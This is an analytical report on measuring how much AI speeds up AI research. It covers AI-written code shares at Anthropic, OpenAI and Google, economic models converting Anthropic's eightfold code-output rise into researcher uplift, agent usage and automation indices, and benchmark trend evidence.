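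## The share of code written by AI and Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output

Staff surveys rely on people imagining their work without AI, which they do badly. Companies can instead use code records to count how much code AI wrote and how much each person produced. According to counts published by AI companies, AI writes 75% to 90% of the code at some companies, and Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. But lines of code measure quantity, and estimating researcher uplift from them requires several more assumptions.

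### From a prediction of 90% to a measured 80%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still decide what the software should do and how to design it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Anthropic later reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits, in percentage terms, before it launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025.

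In September, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer.

That October, Greenblatt used public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to check the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He read the prediction charitably, as being about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it had not come true. AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but only about 50% across the company. He thought a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and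 June 2026.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by its own measurement, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after Amodei's prediction. By this measure, Amodei was at least eight months too early, and Greenblatt's range was about right or slightly early. However, Amodei was much closer than anyone who expected the share to stay near its early 2025 level.

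Some individuals reached 100% AI-written code sooner. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. Cherny is probably among the tool's heaviest users, so his case is weak evidence of the company's average.

### Which code counts

AI's share of code can differ between the lines a tool suggests, those the programmer keeps, those committed (saved to the project's history), and those merged into the shared codebase. Developers in METR's first trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions, so a count of suggested lines would have greatly exaggerated how much of the finished code came from AI. A count of merged lines may leave out scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

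Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code a week, 500 of them written by AI, and its agents also write 4,000 lines of single-use scripts. AI then writes 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code, and either figure could accurately be given as the share of code written by AI. Greenblatt thought the situation at Anthropic was similar in autumn 2025, with AI's share probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code that was at all useful.

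Anthropic's figures for 2026 differ for the same reason. Its leaders have estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the code, including scripts and experimental code. The figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers this figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from automatic code generators. The Decoder used the higher estimate in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

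OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, and added that it was hard to know what percentage was not written by AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) points out that this could mean 80% of committed lines, or that AI plays some part in 80% of coding work, which would include a person writing a function with some help from autocomplete. Brockman's uncertainty about the rest of the code fits the second meaning better.

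According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, Google said AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the results. The April figure was still the latest when EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) discussed it that October.

The choice of repositories can affect the share even more than the choice of lines. In February 2026 METR noted that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. This figure is far below Anthropic's internal share because it covers everyone's projects but only one company's tool.

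| Where and when | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autumn 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, as Greenblatt estimated |
| Technology workers, 2025 | 42% | Committed code that AI generated or significantly assisted, as 1,149 people in a survey by the company Sonar estimated |
| GitHub, February 2026 | About 4% | Commits by Claude Code |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |
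| OpenAI, spring 2026 | About 80% | Unclear |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines attributable to Claude |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments, as its leaders estimated |

Because the definitions differ, the table can't show which company has automated more of its coding. A trend within one company is more informative, if the company keeps the same definition. But any share of code becomes less useful as it approaches 100%, since AI can keep speeding up engineers long after it writes nearly all the lines. The share of code is also a poor guide to the rest of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a much lower figure for research and development as a whole in September.

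### Why a share of 90% is not a tenfold speedup

When AI writes 90% of an engineer's code, her total output may have risen tenfold or not at all. Suppose she used to write 100 lines a day. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 900, her output has risen tenfold. If she writes 10 and AI writes 90, her output hasn't changed. In the second case, she may have gained most of a day for other work, or hardly any time if checking the AI's code takes as long as writing it did.

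Even the tenfold rise in output would be a tenfold speedup only if the new lines were as valuable as the old ones, took no time to request and review, and were all she had to produce. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. His main reason was that AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value, which raises the share much more than useful output. Some staff also use AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test their company's product.

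A reader of the essay on Redwood Research's blog found this surprising. If AI wrote 90% of committed code, the reader would have expected engineers to be at least four times as productive unless code quality had fallen, because developers at good companies are responsible for what they submit. This is a fair objection to treating merged code like throwaway scripts. But review mostly checks whether code is correct and well written, and code can be both while doing something nobody needed very much.

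Amodei doesn't treat the share as a measure of productivity either. In *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), he said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs as many software engineers as before, and perhaps more, because each can achieve more.

### Eight times as many merged lines

Code output per person at least shows how the total has changed. According to Anthropic, lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. Kwa puts output at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

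Anthropic's page uses 2021–2025 as the baseline for the eightfold figure in its introduction and 2024 in its main text. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which should give the same result as 2024 alone because output was flat over those years. Including 2025 would make a modest difference. If output rose steadily that year from the old level to 2.5 times that level, the five-year average would be about 1.15 times the old level, and eight times that average would be about 9 times the old level.

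The page also reports the rise both for engineers "on average" and for the "typical engineer". These could differ a lot if a few people run many agents at once. Kwa interprets the figure as total output divided by the number of contributors, which doesn't measure the median contributor's output.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Code output has also surged outside AI labs. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026.

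If output per person at Anthropic is eight times the old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much code as a person used to produce in total. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did in 2024, since several of them report having written none for months. So either Claude's true share is well above 80%, or much of the remainder is automatically generated code, which adds lines without taking anyone's time. Anthropic's explanation of why its 80% figure is conservative allows for both.

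### From code output to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code would imply about researcher uplift. He first assumes that a merged line is as valuable as it was before 2025, and that AI does nothing to speed up the rest of a researcher's work. His simplest model is again the Cobb-Douglas function, with code and other work as its two inputs:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

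Here *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^*β*. If researchers spent half their time coding, that factor is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, which is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. He is very uncertain about this share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift is quite sensitive to it. The uplift would be 4.3 if researchers had spent 70% of their time coding, exactly 2 if they had spent a third, and below 2 if they had spent less than that. Anthropic hasn't published the true share, which probably differs between its researchers and the engineers who build its infrastructure.

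### Code as a substitute or a complement

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa relaxes this assumption with the more general CES function:

research output = [*β* × code^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) × other work^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Code and other work are both measured relative to their levels before AI. If the cost of code falls by 1% relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work rises by about *σ*%, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. At *σ* = 0 the two are perfect complements, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At *σ* = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When *σ* is very high, code and other work are almost interchangeable.

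Suppose AI makes coding *g* times as fast, and researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. Then

uplift = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

and

rise in code output = *g*^*σ* / uplift^(*σ* − 1).

Nobody has measured *g* at Anthropic, but the company's code output is known to have risen eightfold. For any value of *σ*, Kwa can therefore calculate the coding speed that would produce this rise, and from that the uplift.

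| Elasticity *σ* | Coding speed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with *σ*, although researchers divide their time very differently. At *σ* = 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers cut their coding time to about a third. They still produce eight times as much code because coding is 23 times as fast. The time they save lets them do 1.66 times as much other work, which accounts for most of the gain. At *σ* = 2, extra code is a good replacement for other work, so researchers spend most of the day coding and do only a third as much of anything else. Coding then needs to be only 4.8 times as fast to explain the eightfold output. An eightfold rise means coding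 became either much faster or much more worthwhile, since both together would have raised code output by more than that.

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that the uplift is least sensitive to *σ* when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at *σ* = 0.5 and 6.0 at *σ* = 2. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

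The eightfold rise in code output rules out perfect complements in this model. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by moving all of their time to it, and they would then need only twice as much code. Kwa also considers *σ* = 0.3 implausible, because Anthropic's staff would have to spend only 3.5% of their time coding. If they spend more than 17% of their time coding and code less than 23 times as fast as before, *σ* must be at least 0.5.

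This argument only works if people write no more code than their research needs. Someone already confident that code and other work are strong complements could instead conclude that much of the new code is wasted. The time shares are also hard to judge from outside Anthropic. When an agent writes the code, it isn't obvious whether instructing it and reading its results count as coding. Anthropic could measure the time shares, which Kwa notes would narrow down *σ*. If staff still spent about as much of their time coding as before AI, *σ* would be close to 1.

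### Faster on the easy code

So far the model has treated all code alike, but AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as plotting scripts and internal tools, and less with code where a mistake could ruin an expensive experiment. If so, most of the lines added in an eightfold rise would be less valuable code.

Kwa represents this by splitting code into high-stakes and low-stakes code. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes low-stakes coding 27 times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding 3 times as fast. In his model, the two types are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and researchers still spend half their time coding. He then finds the speedups that would produce eight times as many lines of code in total.

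| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

An uplift of 2.33 means that the eightfold code output is worth about 5.4 times as much as the old output, because 5.4^0.5 is about 2.33. Kwa rejects shares below 30% because they require enormous speedups on low-stakes code, and shares above 90% because AI researchers have always spent much of their coding time on review and large experiments.

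(Kwa's formula for the value of code is slightly inconsistent with his formula for how people divide their time, except in the row for 50%. If one corrects the weights, the four uplifts become 2.76, 2.62, 2.49 and 2.40. The range hardly moves, but uplift now falls as the share of high-stakes code rises, which makes more sense if AI helps less with such code.)

The cube root is an assumption, and a greater imbalance would lower the result. Kwa considers the extreme case in which AI speeds up the writing of a small amount of low-stakes code more than twentyfold and barely speeds up the rest. He finds this unlikely because Anthropic's staff write very little code of any kind by hand, and respondents to METR's survey reported that AI roughly doubled the value of their work.

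### What could bring the estimate below 2

In the Cobb-Douglas model with half of the time spent coding, uplift is below 2 if useful code output has risen less than fourfold. Measured output rose eightfold, so more than half of it would have to be padding or waste for uplift to be that low. Kwa takes three explanations of this kind seriously.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added more lines when they could use it, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, true output has risen about 4.4-fold. His model with two types of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 (or 1.9 to 2.1 with corrected weights).

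Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI already wrote the majority of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors. As a hypothetical example, if AI code is twice as long as it should be, and AI's share went from 60% to 80% while measured output rose from 2.5 to 8, then useful output rose from 1.75 to 4.8. Useful output would have grown 2.7-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for measured output. But verbosity would still have inflated the total, and Kwa acknowledges that it could get worse if researchers stop reading the code.

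An alternative to counting lines is to estimate how long a person would need to reproduce each change. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's public Codex repository by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would take alone and without AI. In a small but growing fraction of cases, what one contributor produced in a day would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. This measure should be less sensitive to padding than line counts, but like any measure of uplift on new tasks, it can still overstate value.

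The second problem Kwa considers is that people now write code that is barely useful. The CES function already allows for some of this, because it gives each additional line less value when code and other work are complements. Kwa thinks any further discount needs a separate justification. But his own lower bound for the value of such code is only 4% of the value of ordinary code that takes equally long to write by hand. He reasons that most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so it should be worth at least that much if they are willing to spend time on it. If half of Anthropic's output were code worth only 5% to 20% as much as the rest, the eightfold rise would be equivalent to a 4.2- to 4.8-fold rise, and the uplift would be 2.0 to 2.2.

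However, code that takes little effort to write with AI can still be useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would not otherwise have done this work, so it was worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but it clearly had some value.

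The third problem is that people may spend their time badly. All the models estimate the value of code from how much of it researchers choose to write, but researchers may also write code because using agents is fun or convenient, or because the company encourages it. Developers in METR's first trial used AI even though it slowed them down. Kwa attributes part of that to inexperience, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic, but he expects the problem to grow as AI gets faster.

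The explanations can also combine. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who worked on the first trial, commented on a draft that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the code might have very little value. Useful output would then have risen by a factor of only about 2.5, and the uplift would be about 1.6. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible for an individual researcher, but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric.

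Rush was also more worried about whom the figure covers. Anthropic divides its output by the number of people who contributed code in the past twelve months. The average falls if salespeople start to write small programs and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that either effect is large. He only briefly mentions a more serious possibility, that the extra code comes mainly from people who don't do research. Anthropic also builds products, so its code output could grow a great deal without speeding up its research.

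The uplift could also be higher than the estimate of 2.83. If AI made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything other than coding, the estimate would rise to 3.22. Code output was still growing quickly, and by Kwa's extrapolation it was more than ten times the old level by the end of June.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. This seems reasonable, but Rush's estimate of 1.6 requires no extreme assumptions, and both figures would be lower if researchers spent less of their time coding. With Greenblatt's central conversion, an uplift of 1.6 would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and 2.5 would make it about 1.4 times as fast. Both are well below the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic in the autumn, though AI assistance may not have caused all of that increase.

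## How much of the research work AI does at OpenAI and Anthropic

Coding is only one part of AI research, so AI can write nearly all of a company's code while people still do most of the other work. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published measurements that cover research more broadly. OpenAI reported how much its researchers use agents and for what, and Anthropic estimated how much of its research AI leads. These figures describe how much of the work AI does, which can rise a great deal without making research much faster.

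### A list of research tasks

Economists usually track automation by dividing jobs into tasks. Their standard source for these tasks is O\*NET, which covers about 1,000 US jobs, but its descriptions are too vague for tracking the automation of AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

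Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list for leading AI companies, with more than sixty tasks in six phases.

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
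| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other organisations' work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. In the run phase, for instance, it separated watching a training run for problems from keeping the hardware working. It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

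| Level | What AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces of the task, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
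| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. A list of tasks based on how people work today could also become misleading, because AI systems might skip some of them. For example, they may not need to write memos summarising their results if they have other ways of sharing them.

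OpenAI used the six phases to classify its agents' work, and Anthropic used the scale.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

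At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, they were using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

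Agents' total running time was less than researchers' total working time until June. By mid-August, it was 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, and that the total includes the hours of every agent running at the same time, including agents started by other agents.

OpenAI also measured its agents' output in each phase, in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Output grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure, part of the build phase, was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and run monitoring also grew notably. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

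Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to cancel a training run might take one sentence while the code for the run takes thousands of lines. Agents could therefore make many important decisions and still produce few planning tokens. But the count is consistent with OpenAI's own description, in which people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

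Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to give technical help to researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. This suggests that agents have saved some experts' time, which a count of agents' activity doesn't measure.

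OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests from January to July. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, and success rates generally rose in several groups. However, the analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the open-ended work, where success is hardest to define.

People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, so researchers usually couldn't hand over a day's work and come back to a finished result. This is compatible with the "research intern" claim, since OpenAI's definition includes human direction. The figure doesn't measure how much time the agents saved, because an intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging.

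### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed on September 17, a few days after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. It covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, one concern is that AI could move from collaborating with people to leading, and so make more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research.

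*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured its use of AI in model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned each kind a level on Epoch AI's scale.

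In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, so for at least 64% of the work, Claude did large pieces while people made the decisions and put the results together.

The size of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months depends on where the scale sets its thresholds. AI leads a task when AI completes most of it. If AI did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, the share of tasks it led would jump from zero to 100%, while people's part of the work would shrink by less than a fifth. Anthropic's tasks surely vary much more than that, but many could have been just below the threshold in February, so that a modest improvement moved them across it.

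The index rose much more than the pace of progress, which only doubled in a year by METR's estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

The sources of the task list may also make the index overstate how much of its former research work Anthropic has automated. Slack messages and work records probably capture a request for code better than an afternoon spent thinking about what a result means. Records from July also include work that people took on because AI had made it easier, and AI is especially likely to lead such work. The evaluator could err in either direction, so a check by human researchers would be useful, like the one in METR's analysis of transcripts.

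OpenAI's finding about interventions could be consistent with a high score on this scale. At the "leads" level, a person still corrects the AI and approves its output, so an eight-hour task with one correction could qualify.

### Why an agent's hour is not a researcher's hour

An hour of agent running time does not correspond to a fixed amount of human labour. An agent can write in minutes what would take a person a day, or run for hours without producing anything useful. Mythos Preview's session of repeated experiments, for example, would have counted as a lot of agent time. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that agents have quadrupled its research staff.

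Even if an agent-hour were worth as much as a researcher's hour, the agents would multiply parallel labour, not serial labour, by 4.1. With the higher of Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents, 0.7, effective labour would rise by a factor of about 2.7. Greenblatt's central conversion would then make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. With the lower exponent, 0.3, overall progress would be less than 1.2 times as fast.

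Anthropic's ratio is higher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. But Anthropic's figure covers the company, including sales and legal staff, while OpenAI's covers only its research organisation, so comparing them can't show which company's research benefits more from AI.

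### Experiments also depend on chips

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in data starting in January 2025. This seems to be a closer measure of research progress than agent-hours. The number rose as staff adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

Suppose a researcher used to run ten experiments a week and now runs twenty. An agent might be writing the code twice as fast, or a new data centre might have given everyone twice as many chips. The researcher might also have split each experiment into two smaller ones, which could use the chips better or only raise the count.

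OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August give some idea of how much its researchers want compute. In the week after OpenAI imposed extra security rules on August 7, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments to run as soon as chips became free, as one would expect if compute is a bottleneck. But a company would be unlikely to leave its chips idle in any case, and the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

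### Ninety per cent automated and not twice as fast

Research tasks differ greatly in how long they take and how well AI does them. As AI speeds up some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the rest, and OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will become the important bottlenecks.

A hypothetical research project has 100 tasks and takes one researcher 80 hours. Ninety are small jobs, such as fixing a script or plotting a result. They take 20 minutes each, or 30 hours in all. The other ten, such as choosing the next experiment or working out why a result looks odd, take five hours each, or 50 hours in all.

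If AI takes over all ninety small jobs, it does 90% of the tasks, but the project still takes 50 hours, which is only 1.6 times as fast. If the researcher spends five minutes checking each of the AI's results, the project takes 57.5 hours, which is 1.39 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's central conversion, researcher uplifts of 1.6 and 1.39 would make overall progress about 1.20 and 1.13 times as fast.

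The share of work that AI has taken over depends on how tasks are weighted. The ninety small jobs make up 90% of the researcher's tasks. They took 37.5% of the researcher's time before AI, and checking them takes 13% now. The hours that tasks took before AI are the best guide to the time saved, but a company can't get them if it started keeping records only after its staff adopted agents.

A real researcher would probably gain somewhat more by running extra small analyses now that they take little effort. But agents also create work. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded with "meta-work", which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

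### Measurements that would bring a multiplier closer

Two publications from early 2026 propose what companies could measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* has 14 metrics, some of which concern safety and oversight. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and lists signs to look for inside AI companies. Both lists cover spending, staffing, the use of compute and the pace of algorithmic progress.

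| Measurement | What it would show | What a multiplier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | A shift from paying people to paying for machines | Whether research got faster |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether AI is replacing some staff | What the remaining staff achieve |
| How often people review or correct AI's work | How independently agents work | The value of the work and the time saved |
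| How researchers divide their time | Which tasks have become bottlenecks | How well AI's work can substitute for those tasks |
| Trials of research tasks with and without AI | Researcher uplift on those tasks | The effect of limited compute and of work outside the trial |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | The rate of algorithmic progress | The rate without AI |

The first three rows mostly measure the extent of automation, like the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published. Some are also easy to misread, since compute's share of spending could rise because AI has replaced researchers or because the company is training larger models. Junior positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, which fits with AI taking over entry-level work but doesn't show how much faster the remaining staff work.

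Another useful sign on CSET's list is whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Toner and colleagues call this an "expanding pie". If AI research works this way, progress could become very fast while people remain central to it. The meta-work at Anthropic might be an early example, but it might be temporary if agents soon learn to monitor one another. An index based on a fixed list of tasks would leave out this new work, so it could approach 100% while people were still busy.

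Workshop participants disagreed about what rising automation would mean. Those who expected rapid progress could take a jump like Anthropic's as a sign that AI will soon take over the remaining tasks. Those who expected a plateau could reply that AI first takes over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so quick progress on them only means that AI reaches the harder tasks sooner. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle this disagreement in advance.

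Data on how researchers spend their time would be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes software that automatically records how much time they spend on each activity, though companies would have to develop it and protect staff privacy. These records would supply one of the main missing numbers in Kwa's estimate, the share of time that Anthropic's researchers spend coding. They would also show whether researchers are spending more of their time on the decide and design phases, as expected if those are the new bottlenecks.

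A trial would come closest to measuring researcher uplift directly. The proposed trials compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same research tasks. They go further than METR's developer trials, which covered software tasks and had no AI-only group. But such trials are expensive because skilled participants are scarce. They would also share the main weakness of benchmarks, because tasks neat enough for an experiment leave out much of what makes research hard.

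The measurement closest to a software progress multiplier is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. CSET's list suggests measuring performance by training loss, which is how badly a model predicts its training text, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests using scores on tests of ability. Test scores are better for this purpose because they also capture gains from reasoning. Companies could calculate some of these figures from data they already have, but they might need to train new models to get others.

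Either version measures only the rate of progress with AI. METR (2026) notes that estimating AI's contribution to capability gains also requires estimating the contributions of human research and training compute. The figures also lag, because nobody can observe a gain until it is present in a model.

Suppose a lab used to halve the compute needed for a fixed score twice a year and now does so four times a year. Its rate of algorithmic progress has doubled. If its experiment compute has also doubled, the extra chips account for a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, under Greenblatt's formula. Explaining the remaining factor of 1.46 would require a researcher uplift of 2 if nothing else had changed. The lab could then use a trial or time records to test whether an uplift of 2 is plausible. If the measured uplift were 1.3 instead, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.16, and the lab would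 have to look to new hires or new methods to explain the rest.

This calculation needs records of experiment compute over time. Anthropic's September figures include how it divided computing power between AI development and safety research, but only for one week in July, so they can't be used to measure growth in experiment compute. This may be the easiest of the missing numbers for a company to supply, because it already has to keep track of its chips.

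## Evidence from public benchmarks and open research

Outsiders don't have a lab's time records or chip counts, but they can test the models it releases and follow public research. If AI is making AI research much faster, benchmark scores should rise faster, and perhaps progress in open contests that reward better algorithms should too. Benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024, but public work on algorithms has not sped up noticeably.

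### When capability trends sped up

Epoch AI compared eight curves in its April 2026 analysis, which found an acceleration in three of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted results over the next six months.

The three measures that accelerated were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of several mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line, and acceleration means the doublings come faster. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

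The trend steepened in 2024, when the first reasoning models were released. Epoch AI points to several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning after initial training, more computing power spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Coding agents came too late to have caused the change, since Anthropic didn't launch Claude Code until February 2025. The speedup of 1.1x to 1.2x that researchers at leading labs estimated in late 2024 is also far too small to make a trend two to three times as steep.

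*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an update to METR's measure, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. On this view, much of the acceleration came from putting compute into a new kind of training, and it would fade when reinforcement learning's share could no longer rise quickly.

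The timing doesn't rule out that agents have since helped sustain the faster pace. Epoch AI also couldn't determine the trend's shape, because several curves that keep getting steeper fit each individual measure well too. A new training method would probably produce a single change of slope, while AI that speeds up its own development should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. The data up to April 2026 aren't enough to distinguish these two patterns.

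The measures are also noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better. With this much noise, researchers can't date a change in slope very precisely.

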